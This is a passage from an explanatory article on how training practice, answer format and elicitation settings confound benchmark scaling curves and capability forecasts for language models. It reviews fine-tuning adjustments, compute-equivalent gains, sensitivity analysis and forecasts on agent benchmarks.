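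The choice of November 2023 as the cutoff hardly matters either. With a cutoff of September 2023 or January 2024, the newer models led by 6 to 7 points on MMLU and 15 to 16 on GSM8K before fine-tuning, and by no more than 1.4 points after it. The researchers also split the models by language instead of date. Models trained on both English and Chinese text led those trained mainly on English by 9 points on MMLU and 12 on GSM8K, and fine-tuning removed this gap too. The two splits overlap, but several older families were trained on both languages and several newer ones mainly on English. Release date therefore seems to be a rough marker for training practices rather than the cause of the lead.

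### Creating the gap and removing it

If practice explains the newer models' lead, giving older models practice should produce a similar lead. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues tested this using only models from before November 2023. They left one copy of each model unchanged and fine-tuned a second copy of each model that had been trained with at least 7 × 10²¹ FLOP, the compute of the smallest newer model.

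The fine-tuned copies led by 8.6 points on MMLU and 22.3 on GSM8K, slightly larger leads than the newer models had. This makes sense because every fine-tuned copy had been trained for the task, while some of the newer models may not have been. Fine-tuning both groups reduced the gap to 0.6 points on each benchmark.

The experiment shows that practice is enough to create a lead of the right size and that equal fine-tuning can remove it. But the researchers used the same datasets for both, so the practised models had little left to learn the second time. Equal fine-tuning might remove less of a lead that a developer built with different data or much more data.

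### The same questions in two formats

Another experiment changed the format of the questions. ARC Challenge, a set of school-level questions, and HellaSwag, a test of common sense, normally use cloze scoring. The evaluator calculates the probability the model assigns to each possible answer as a continuation of the question, and counts the most probable one as the model's answer. In MMLU's multiple-choice format, the prompt lists the options and the model has to pick one. A model could correctly complete "Plants absorb" with "carbon dioxide" under cloze scoring and still get the multiple-choice version wrong, for example because small models tend to choose "A" whatever the question.

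| Benchmark | Gap with cloze scoring (points) | Gap with multiple choice (points) | Gap with multiple choice after fine-tuning (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC Challenge | 0.1 | 12.0 | 1.4 |
| HellaSwag | 1.2 | 11.4 | 0.9 |
| MMLU | 0.8 | 6.8 | 0.5 |

The table gives the size of the gap between newer and older models at equal compute. Only the three gaps in the middle column are statistically significant. (The MMLU figure there comes from a separate fit and differs slightly from the 7.3 above.)

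Leaked test questions are a poor explanation for this pattern. If newer models had memorised ARC, they should have had an advantage with cloze scoring too. They led only when they had to choose from a list, which suggests that they were better at multiple choice, not that they knew more. Memorisation isn't entirely ruled out on MMLU, since a model that had memorised only the letters of the right answers would also lose its advantage under cloze scoring.

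This check needs no training, so it is a good one to try first. It requires the probabilities that the model assigns to given text. It works only for tests with fixed options, so it can't be used on GSM8K.

### How the curve itself changes

Fine-tuning also moved the onset, the point where scores begin to rise. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues tested the older models at several stages of fine-tuning and fitted two curves at each stage, one with an onset and one that was a straight line in log compute.

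| Fine-tuning examples | MMLU onset (FLOP) | R² of a straight line |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.3 × 10²² | 0.63 |
| 6,400 | 5.6 × 10²¹ | 0.80 |
| 16,000 | 1.1 × 10²¹ | 0.91 |
| 64,000 | 5.6 × 10²⁰ | 0.95 |

The onset fell by a factor of about 23. On GSM8K, it fell from 2.2 × 10²² to 1.3 × 10²¹ FLOP after training on 320,000 examples, and the R² of a straight-line fit rose from 0.52 to 0.86.

The two changes are closely related, because a straight line fits badly when many models sit on the flat part of the curve. Before fine-tuning, seven of the eight Pythia models were below the compute level where MMLU scores start to rise. After fine-tuning on 64,000 examples, only the two smallest were, so nearly all the models were on the rising part.

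Giving every model the same training for the task removed the jump on MMLU without a change of metric, whereas switching from accuracy to the Brier score did not remove it. An analyst who sees a jump on a multiple-choice test should therefore suspect the answer format before concluding that the knowledge appears suddenly at some level of compute.

The newer models' lead may come partly from an earlier onset, meaning that their scores start to rise at lower compute. This shift would appear in the regression as a constant gain because almost no newer model has less compute than the older models' onset.

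Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues also compared the best scores reached at each level of training compute, measuring the area between the frontier of the older models and the frontier of all models. Fine-tuning reduced this area from 0.18 to 0.03 on MMLU, the sixfold drop they emphasise, and from 0.42 to 0.08 on GSM8K, about a fivefold drop. Most of the apparent progress per unit of training compute therefore came from differences in how well the models were prepared for the task. Newer models can still be cheaper to run for similar performance, because many developers now train smaller models on more text. Llama 3 8B, for example, roughly matches Llama 2 70B, which took similar compute to train but costs much more to run.

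### Could fine-tuning erase real differences?

Fine-tuning is useful as an adjustment only if differences between models remain afterward. Large models still scored far above small ones after fine-tuning, and the R² of the onset curve on MMLU rose from 0.94 to 0.99.

Fine-tuning could still have erased a real advantage of the newer models. The 600,000 mathematics examples may have taught the older models mathematics as well as how to handle the test, so the gap could have closed even if the newer models were better at mathematics beforehand. On MMLU, the cloze results show independently that the newer models' lead depended on the format. GSM8K has no such check, so the inference is weaker there.

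The statistics are also less conclusive for GSM8K than for MMLU. In a separate analysis, Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues split the newer models' lead into a part due to practice and a part due to everything else. The part due to practice was 7.1 points on MMLU (standard error 1.8) and 16.8 on GSM8K (3.2). The remainder was −0.4 points on MMLU (0.9) and 0.0 on GSM8K (3.2). A rough 95% interval for the remainder runs from −2.2 to +1.4 points on MMLU and from −6 to +6 on GSM8K. Newer models could therefore have a real advantage of several points on GSM8K that this analysis would not detect.

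Five harder benchmarks gave mixed results. The researchers reused the models they had already fine-tuned and did not prepare new training data.

| Benchmark | Newer models' lead before (points) | Gap after fine-tuning (points) |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU Pro | 3.6 | 2.4 |
| BIG-Bench Hard | 2.5 | 1.5 |
| MATH Level 5 | 1.6 | 1.3 |
| MuSR | 1.5 | 0.0 |
| GPQA | 1.4 | 0.2 |

The remaining gaps on MMLU Pro and MATH Level 5 are statistically significant. They could reflect real progress or a poor match between the training data and these tests. MMLU Pro has ten options per question, while most of the training questions had four. When the researchers cut MMLU Pro to four options, the gap fell from 4.9 points before fine-tuning to a statistically insignificant 1.6 after it, which supports the poor-match explanation for that test. For MATH Level 5, they suggest that the test uses much more mathematical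 notation than the training data, but they didn't test this explanation. An analyst shouldn't assume that every gap left after fine-tuning comes from poor training data, because then no result could count as real progress.

Zhang, Dominguez-Olmedo and Hardt (2026), in *Train-before-Test Harmonizes Language Model Rankings*, fine-tuned 61 models separately on the training data of each of 24 benchmarks and compared the benchmarks' rankings of the models before and after. Fine-tuning raised the average Kendall's τ between two benchmarks from 0.52 to 0.76. Kendall's τ is the share of model pairs that two benchmarks put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders, so on average two benchmarks agreed on about 88% of model pairs, up from 76%. Agreement improved for 274 of the 276 pairs of benchmarks.

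More agreement does not prove that the new rankings are better, because the rankings would also agree more if fine-tuning erased each model's real specialities and left only the effects of size and general training. Zhang and colleagues found that base models' perplexity (a measure of how badly a model predicts text) before any fine-tuning predicted their benchmark scores after it, so fine-tuning preserved existing general differences. Whether fine-tuning also preserved special strengths, such as in medicine or mathematics, is less clear, since a single factor accounted for 86% of the variation in scores afterwards. The study also left out six benchmarks on which fine-tuning had odd results, such as failing to improve more than a fifth of the models.

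### A stand-in for pretraining data

Nobody outside a company can retrain its model without the practice material. Fine-tuning is a cheaper substitute for that experiment, but it identifies the cause of the lead only under certain assumptions, which Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues set out.

The researchers assume that extra practice stops helping after a certain amount, and that their datasets are large enough to reach that point. If the datasets were too small, the newer models would probably have kept part of their lead, so an error in this assumption is unlikely to explain why the lead disappeared on MMLU and GSM8K.

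The more doubtful assumption is that fine-tuning after the main training run has much the same effect as mixing similar material into that run. The researchers tested this by training a classifier to tell older models from newer ones using only their compute and score. It was right 64.6% of the time on MMLU and 73.9% on GSM8K, where guessing gives 50%. When fine-tuned older models replaced the originals, its accuracy fell to 52.2% and 52.5%. The fine-tuned older models look like newer ones in their scores for a given amount of compute, but with so few models a classifier could easily miss a small difference. Similar scores also don't prove that the models acquired the same abilities.

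König and colleagues give a reason for caution from privacy research. Models tend to forget examples they saw once early in training, whereas fine-tuning shows them the same examples several times at the end. Studies that use fine-tuning as a substitute for ordinary training therefore overestimate how much private text a model memorises. Practice just before a test could likewise have a stronger effect than the same practice spread through a long training run.

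A controlled experiment shows that the choice of pretraining data can have a large effect on benchmark scores. *Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks* (2025) describes more than 500 models trained with 10¹⁹ to 10²² FLOP. The researchers ranked web documents by their similarity to the benchmarks' training examples, kept the most similar ones and removed overlaps with the test questions. Models trained on this data needed less than half the compute (a factor of 2.1) to match the average score of models trained on a strong existing dataset. This shifts the scaling curve left by about a third of an order of magnitude.

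Whether that gain is an artefact depends on what the documents taught. Models trained this way did best on the targeted benchmarks but lost some breadth. When the researchers targeted 39 other benchmarks, though, the models matched or beat those trained on the existing dataset on the original benchmarks. Some of the selected documents must therefore have taught useful things beyond any one test, and a short round of fine-tuning on test-like questions might not remove that advantage.

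The best amount of filtering also changed with scale, from keeping the top 3% of the text at 10²⁰ FLOP to the top 30% at 10²³. Using one filter for a whole series of models will favour some sizes over others, much as Kaplan's fixed warmup did.

König and colleagues also object that fine-tuning changes the question from how pretraining affects ability to how well a model adapts to the test task, which is a problem of construct validity. Adaptability is the right thing to measure for a company that plans to fine-tune a model anyway. Someone who will use the model as released needs the unadjusted score, because the developer's preparation is part of what they get.

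### Reasoning models

In *Test-time RL alignment exposes task familiarity artifacts in LLM benchmarks*, Wang and Heckel (2026) applied the idea to models trained to reason through math problems. They found that the choice of fine-tuning data can itself be a hidden variable. When they fine-tuned one small model separately on 1,000 examples from each of four reasoning datasets, its accuracy on MATH500, a set of 500 math problems, varied by more than 16 points depending on the dataset.

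They therefore used reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good answers, and needed only one labelled example. The model first practises on that example to learn the format. It then writes 32 answers to each benchmark question, and the training program rewards those that match the most common answer, without using the answer key. Changing the labelled example moved the result by less than 1 point.

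The models are in effect trained on the test questions, so Wang and Heckel checked for overfitting. When they trained models on half of MATH500, the models scored almost the same on that half as on the other half.

They compared Qwen2.5-Math-7B with versions that other teams had trained further for reasoning. In published results, those versions led the original by an average of 27 points. After every model received the same training for the task, the average gap nearly vanished. However, DeepSeek-R1-Distill, a version trained on a stronger model's output, kept a consistent lead.

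The 27 points cannot be attributed to practice alone, because the scores come from different papers, which may have used different prompts or token limits. After practice, the original Llama-3.2-3B rose from a published 0.6% on MATH500 to 40.5%, while a version trained for reasoning fell from a published 50.0% to 46.3%. Extra practice should not lower a score, so the test settings probably differed.

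Wang and Heckel also limited answers to 3,072 tokens. This may have lowered the scores of models that reason at length, such as DeepSeek-R1-Distill, whose real lead could be larger. Repeating the experiment with several token limits would show whether the other versions also regain some of their lead.

The adjustment is also harder to interpret here. The other teams had used reinforcement learning or fine-tuning to improve mathematical reasoning, and Wang and Heckel then gave the original model reinforcement learning on mathematics problems. The result is good evidence that a short round of training can bring out most of the improvement that the longer training achieved. The longer training may still be useful to people who use the models without training them further.

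### Where the method can be used

The evaluator needs the model's weights or a developer willing to do the fine-tuning, so outsiders usually can't test closed frontier models this way. The 56 base models were trained between 2021 and mid-2024, the 61 models in the ranking study have at most 14 billion parameters, and the Qwen reasoning models have at most 7 billion. None of these studies shows how much of the progress among the largest models of 2026 comes from training for the task.

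The method also needs suitable training data. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues acknowledge that if a developer trained on task data that nobody else has, the advantage may be difficult to correct. Wang and Heckel's method avoids most of this problem but fails where the most common answer is unreliable. They consider it unsuitable for writing code, where two correct programs can look quite different. On a test of medical diagnosis, a small model trained without the labelled example learned to answer "appendicitis" 99.93% of the time, because unanimous answers earned the reward even when they were wrong.

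Fine-tuning the 56 models took about 10,000 hours on H100 chips, compared with about 400 hours for all the testing. Wang and Heckel's method takes less compute. For one small model on GSM8K, it took 6.6 times as long as an ordinary test, while ordinary fine-tuning took 32 times as long. An evaluator with limited compute can start by fine-tuning a few older and newer models that were trained with similar compute, and fine-tune the rest of the models on the curve only if the gap between the older and newer ones shrinks.

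## Forecasting when a second variable may remain

After the checks, a forecaster must decide which setting to forecast for and how uncertain the forecast should be. Both decisions depend on whether the setting's effect is the same at every scale, changes with scale, or can't be separated from the effect of compute.

### One forecast for each outcome

If a setting adds about the same number of points at every scale, one slope fits both settings, and the forecaster only has to state which setting the forecast assumes. The four invented models from earlier scored 20, 30, 52 and 62 at 10²² to 10²⁵ FLOP. The evaluator tested the two largest with a better setting, which added 12 points. The table extends the lines to a model trained with 10²⁶ FLOP, assuming as before that each score is uncertain by 3 points.

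| Forecast | Points per tenfold increase | Expected score at 10²⁶ FLOP | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ignoring the setting | 14.8 | 78 | 3.7 |
| With the better setting | 10 | 72 | 5.0 |
| With the old setting | 10 | 60 | 10.7 |

The naive forecast has the smallest standard error, but it is too high for both settings because the line extrapolates the setting along with compute. If we code the old setting as 0 and the better one as 1, the trend in this code across the four models reaches 1.5 at 10²⁶ FLOP, so the forecast is 60 + 12 × 1.5 = 78. It would be correct only if the evaluator found a further improvement half as large as the last one.

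That could happen, but a forecaster who expects it should say so. In *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023) expected tools, prompts and agent scaffolds to keep improving. They thought some other techniques, such as asking a model the same question many times and taking the most common answer, might be one-time gains.

If the effect changes with scale, each setting needs its own curve. In the earlier comparison of invented prompts, prompt A rose by 10 points per tenfold increase in compute and reached 60 at 10²⁵ FLOP, while prompt C rose by 14 and reached 66. At 10²⁶ FLOP, the forecasts are 70 for A and 80 for C, so an average of 75 would be wrong for both.

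An interaction is easy to miss with few models. In the four-model example, the slopes appear equal because scores rise by 10 points under each setting, but each slope comes from just two models. The difference between the slopes is therefore uncertain by 6 points per tenfold increase in compute. The forecast for 10²⁶ FLOP should have a wider range than the table shows unless the forecaster has other evidence that the slopes are equal.

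In the earlier case where the evaluator improved the setting before testing each larger model, the data can't separate the effects of compute and the setting. Suppose those scores rose from 20 to 65 in steps of 15. If the evaluator keeps improving the setting at the same pace, the next score should be 80. If the evaluator leaves the setting unchanged, the score could be anywhere from 65, if compute contributed nothing, to 80, if compute contributed everything. The forecast should give that whole range and identify the run that would narrow it.

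Here, that run uses the smallest model under the newest setting. A score of 20 would mean that the three improvements had no effect, and a score of 65 that they accounted for the whole gain. A score of 35 would mean that they added 5 points each, which leaves 10 per step for compute and gives a forecast of 75. This assumes that the improvements help all models equally. The evaluator can check this by also running the largest model under the oldest setting, where it should score 50 if the assumption holds. A score of 40 would mean that the improvements add 25 points for the largest model and only 15 for the smallest.

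### Expressing a setting as compute

A gain of 12 points means little to someone who doesn't know the benchmark. Davidson and colleagues convert such gains into training compute. They take a model trained with compute C, measure its score with an improved setting, and estimate the compute C′ that a model would need to reach the same score without the improvement. The ratio C′/C is the compute-equivalent gain. On a straight line in log compute it is

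gain = 10^(c/b)

where c is the effect of the setting and b is the slope. In the four-model example, this is 10^(12/10), or about 16. The better setting is worth as much on this test as training with 16 times the compute.

Davidson and colleagues calculated gains this way from published results. In one study of mathematics problems, about 200 times as much training compute raised accuracy from 52% to 72%. Training a second model to check every step of a solution, instead of only the final answer, added 8 points. The gain was therefore 200^(8/20), or about 8. For many other techniques they could give only a lower bound, because a small model with the technique beat a larger one without it. Most of their estimates were above 5, and many were above 20.

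The measure becomes unreliable when compute barely improves the score, because it divides by the slope. If the slope in the example were 2 points instead of 10, the same 12 points would equal a millionfold increase in compute. Davidson and colleagues had this problem with Minerva, a Google model fine-tuned on scientific text. Their straight-line estimate for fine-tuning plus majority voting on the MATH benchmark was equivalent to a 1.2-million-fold increase in compute, and they considered some of these estimates implausibly high. They consider the measure meaningless for scaffolds that let a model do something it otherwise couldn't.

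Even a reasonable slope estimate leaves the gain very uncertain. With a slope of 10 ± 3 points, the gain in the example ranges from about 8 to 52. Using the confounded slope of 14.8 would give 6.5, so ignoring the setting when fitting the curve also makes the setting look less valuable than it is.

If prompt and scale interact, the compute gain from a better prompt depends on how it is defined. At 10²⁵ FLOP, prompt A would need 4.0 times the compute to match prompt C's 66 points, but prompt C could match prompt A's 60 points with 2.7 times less compute. Davidson and colleagues note that both definitions are valid and that they give different values whenever the gain varies with scale. A forecaster should state the definition and the scale, and avoid applying the figure to much larger models.

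The gain also doesn't include the compute used to run the model. In one example, a system that generated 100 answers and chose the best had a gain above 26 but used about 200 times as much inference compute.

### How strong a hidden variable would have to be

All of this requires a record of the setting. Without one, the forecaster can still ask how strong a hidden variable would have to be to change the conclusion, for example by halving the slope.

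Omitted-variable bias equals c·k, where c is the variable's effect and k is how much the variable rises per tenfold increase in compute. Halving the slope of 14.8 points requires a bias of 7.4 points. How large an effect would produce that bias depends on which models had the better setting.

| Models with the better setting | k | Effect needed to halve the slope (points) |
|---|---|---|
| The two largest | 0.4 | 18.5 |
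| The largest only | 0.3 | 24.7 |
| The second and fourth | 0.2 | 37 |
| The two in the middle | 0 | No effect is large enough |

An effect of 18.5 points is large but possible, since changing the scaffold moved one model's GAIA score by up to 28 points. An effect of 37 points would be much harder to believe.

Often nobody knows enough about the hidden variable to guess c and k. Cinelli and Hazlett (2020), in *Making Sense of Sensitivity*, avoid this by describing its strength as shares of variation:

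|bias| = SE · √df · √(S · T / (1 − T))

SE is the standard error of the fitted slope, estimated from the residuals. The degrees of freedom, df, are the number of models minus the number of fitted constants. T is the share of the variation in log compute that the hidden variable explains. Compute leaves some of the variation in scores unexplained, and S is the share of that remainder that the hidden variable explains. If the regression already includes other variables, both shares refer to the variation that remains after adjusting for them.

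In the four-model example, SE is 1.70 and df is 2, so SE · √df is 2.4. The setting accounts for 80% of the variation in log compute and all of the leftover variation in scores. The formula gives 2.4 × √(0.8/0.2) = 4.8 points, which equals the bias found earlier.

Cinelli and Hazlett also condense the result into one number, the robustness value. It is the share that S and T would both have to reach to reduce the slope by a chosen fraction q:

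robustness value = ½(√(f⁴ + 4f²) − f²), with f = q · |slope| / (SE · √df)

To halve the slope (q = 0.5), a hidden variable would have to account for 91% of the variation in log compute and 91% of the leftover variation in scores. Here f is 3.08 and the robustness value is 0.91.

This is much less reassuring for a scaling curve than it would be for a survey of people. Few human traits are that closely related, but a token limit or scaffold could easily change almost in step with compute. As T approaches 1, the formula no longer puts any limit on the bias.

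Cinelli and Hazlett recommend comparing the hidden variable with one that the analyst has measured. Suppose release date accounts for 85% of the variation in log compute, and the forecaster thinks no hidden setting follows compute more closely than release date does. The bias is then at most 2.4 × √(0.85/0.15), or 5.7 points, so the true slope is at least 9.1. These bounds depend on the forecaster's judgement, and with only four models, the estimates of SE and the shares are unreliable.

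The hidden variable in these formulas can also be a combination of many small ones. Gringras and Salahshoor (2026), in *Frontier Lag*, calculate that if nine settings each retain 95% of a model's performance, 63% remains, and if each retains 90%, 39% remains. They warn that real settings interact and can compensate for one another, so the figures are only illustrative. A forecaster who dismisses each possible variable as too small should still consider their joint effect.

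### Forecasts for low and high elicitation

Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities*, made separate forecasts for weakly and strongly elicited models. They predicted scores in two steps:

rating = m·date + n

score = 1 / (1 + e^−(u·rating + w))

The rating comes from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare answers from two models and choose the better one. The team fitted the straight line only to models that were at the frontier when released, and the S-curve to all the models it had scores for.

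They compared this method with five others on 38 models and six question-and-answer benchmarks. They divided the models into four groups by release date, fitted each method to the oldest group and predicted the next, then added that group to the fit and repeated. The table shows the typical (root mean square) error for frontier models, in percentage points.

| Intermediate step | Starting from release date | Starting from training compute |
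|---|---|---|
| None | 12.5 | 11.9 |
| Chatbot Arena rating | 9.5 | 19.7 |
| Main component of other benchmark scores | 8.2 | 10.5 |

The main component gave the smallest error, but the team used the Arena rating because nearly every frontier model has one. They started from release date because developers rarely publish training compute. Some test periods were only two months long, so the backtest provides little evidence about forecasts a year ahead. It also included no agent benchmarks, where scaffolds matter most.

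For the low-elicitation forecast, Pimpale and colleagues ran 17 models in one simple scaffold, with at most 50 messages and 2 million tokens per task. For the high-elicitation forecast, they added results from public leaderboards. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, for example, solved about 33% of SWE-bench Verified in their scaffold and 62.2% in the best public scaffold.

| Benchmark | Low elicitation, January 2026 | High elicitation, January 2026 | Low elicitation reaches 90% | High elicitation reaches 90% |
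|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified (software repair) | 54% | 87% | January 2028 | March 2026 |
| Cybench (cybersecurity) | 55% | 66% | June 2027 | December 2026 |

Pimpale and colleagues also forecast a score of 0.73 on RE-Bench, where 1 is the expert baseline, but only for low elicitation because there were no public high-elicitation results. Better elicitation makes the forecast date for reaching 90% earlier by 22 months on SWE-bench Verified and by 6 months on Cybench. They suggest that the Cybench gap is smaller because fewer people had worked on elicitation there. If so, the gap could widen as more people try.

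Gringras and Salahshoor cite a published SWE-bench Verified score of 80.8% for Claude Opus 4.6, which came out in February 2026. This is 6 points below the high forecast for January and 27 points above the low one. Another system may have scored higher, so this doesn't prove that the high forecast was too high. The score is also consistent with the forecast's wide range of dates for reaching 90%, from October 2025 to September 2027.

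The high forecast could overshoot for two reasons. First, the S-curve levels off at 100%, which is too high if some of the benchmark's tests reject correct solutions. Second, the high-elicitation data combine simple-scaffold results with leaderboard entries. If the leaderboard entries came mostly from newer models, some of the curve's rise would come from better scaffolds rather than better models, as in the naive forecast of 78.

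The 80.8% doesn't test the low forecast, because Opus 4.6 ran at its highest reasoning setting, but older results suggest that the forecast was too low. Claude Opus 4 and 4.5, both released before January 2026, scored at least 73.2% with every scaffold listed in the survey *From Question Answering to Task Completion*. Those scaffolds may have been better than the simple one, but probably not by enough to explain a 19-point gap.

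Pimpale and colleagues had warned of a likely cause. They fitted their curves mostly to models from before developers began training models to reason at length. How well a model uses its tokens can change even when the scaffold and token limit stay the same, so progress could speed up even on the low-elicitation curve.

### Typical or best elicitation

Researchers disagree about which kind of elicitation a forecast should use. The case for the best available elicitation is strongest when the forecast concerns dangerous capabilities. Davidson and colleagues point out that people can keep improving a model after its release, often for less than 1% of its original training cost. A forecast based on typical settings could therefore miss what a determined group will achieve. Davidson and colleagues suggest a safety buffer, in which developers apply protections before a model reaches the capability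 level they consider hazardous.

Typical settings better reflect what most users will get. They also tend to give cleaner trends, because an evaluator can use the same simple setup for years. Pimpale and colleagues acknowledge that the scaffolds behind their high-elicitation scores almost always differ from one data point to the next. McFadyen and colleagues want evaluators to measure performance at low budgets as well as high ones, because low-budget results show what people with little money can do with a model, including those who would misuse it.

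METR's time horizons fall between the two. According to Starace, METR said in its original time-horizon paper that proper elicitation can make a very large difference, and it treated the published horizons as reasonable lower bounds. METR spent two to three engineer-weeks tuning scaffolds for two of the models and less on the others.

This reading makes sense for a single model, since more work on elicitation would probably raise its score. But a line through lower bounds can still overestimate the next model. Suppose two models one tenfold step apart could score 40 and 50 with the best elicitation, so that the next would score 60. An evaluator who tunes the scaffold only for the newer model might measure 30 and 50. Neither score exceeds what the model could achieve, but the line through them predicts 70. If the evaluator instead tunes it only for the older model and measures 40 and 45, the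 line predicts 50.

For a trend, equal effort on every model therefore matters more than maximum effort on some. Forecasts of dangerous capabilities should use the best elicitation that the evaluator can apply to old and new models alike, and allow for further improvement. Forecasts of everyday use should use typical settings. Forecasters should not derive one forecast from the other by assuming that the gap will shrink as models improve, because Starace found no consistent shrinkage on GAIA.

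### What published evaluations leave out

Published papers often test old models, which is another problem for forecasters who build a curve from them. Gringras and Salahshoor identified 18,574 papers, most from 2022 to early 2026, that evaluate language models in fields such as medicine, law and programming. They used a language model to extract the details and checked the results against a sample that two people had coded.

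They measured how far each paper's best model was behind the best model available when the researchers ran the test. Their scale is Epoch AI's capabilities index, which combines many benchmarks and puts GPT-5 at 150. Across the 12,668 papers they could score, the median gap was 10.45 points, which is larger than the 7.9 points between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4.5.

The size of the gap is uncertain because most papers don't give the test date. Gringras and Salahshoor usually assumed it was 180 days before publication. The median gap rises to 14.84 points if the assumed delay is zero and falls to 3.83 if it is a year. In the 746 scored papers that gave a usable date, the median gap was 3.52 points, though those papers may not be typical.

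The gap reflects which models researchers chose, not how well they elicited them, but it can distort a forecast in a similar way. Between March 2023 and April 2026, the frontier rose by about 12.5 index points a year, while the gap widened by about 4.1 points a year. Plotting published results by publication date would therefore show only about two thirds of the frontier's growth. Plotting models by release date avoids most of this error.

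It is harder to correct for settings that papers don't report. Of the papers whose full text Gringras and Salahshoor could read, 71.9% described the prompting strategy. Only 21.2% of those testing a reasoning model reported whether reasoning was on, and 5.6% of those testing a model that can use tools reported whether the model had tools. Of 3,052 papers, 36 disclosed every setting that applied.

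To improve this, they propose a 13-item checklist for individual evaluations, called VERSIO-AI, which includes the exact model version, test date, reasoning mode, tools, scaffold, prompt and number of runs. A scaling curve needs more than that, because readers also have to know what changed from one point to the next. Anyone who publishes one should disclose:

- the exact version, release date and test date of every model, and how the analyst chose the models
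- the training compute or other quantity on the horizontal axis, with its source and likely error
- the prompt, answer format, reasoning setting, tools, scaffold and scoring rule for each point, with "unknown" where nobody recorded them
- the token limit and number of attempts, with scores at several budgets if possible
- any known training on material like the test
- which settings changed along the axis, how much effort went into elicitation for each model, and which models ran under more than one setting
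- the fitted equation, its floor and ceiling, and the results for individual tasks
- the setting that any forecast assumes, and how strong a hidden variable would have to be to halve the slope
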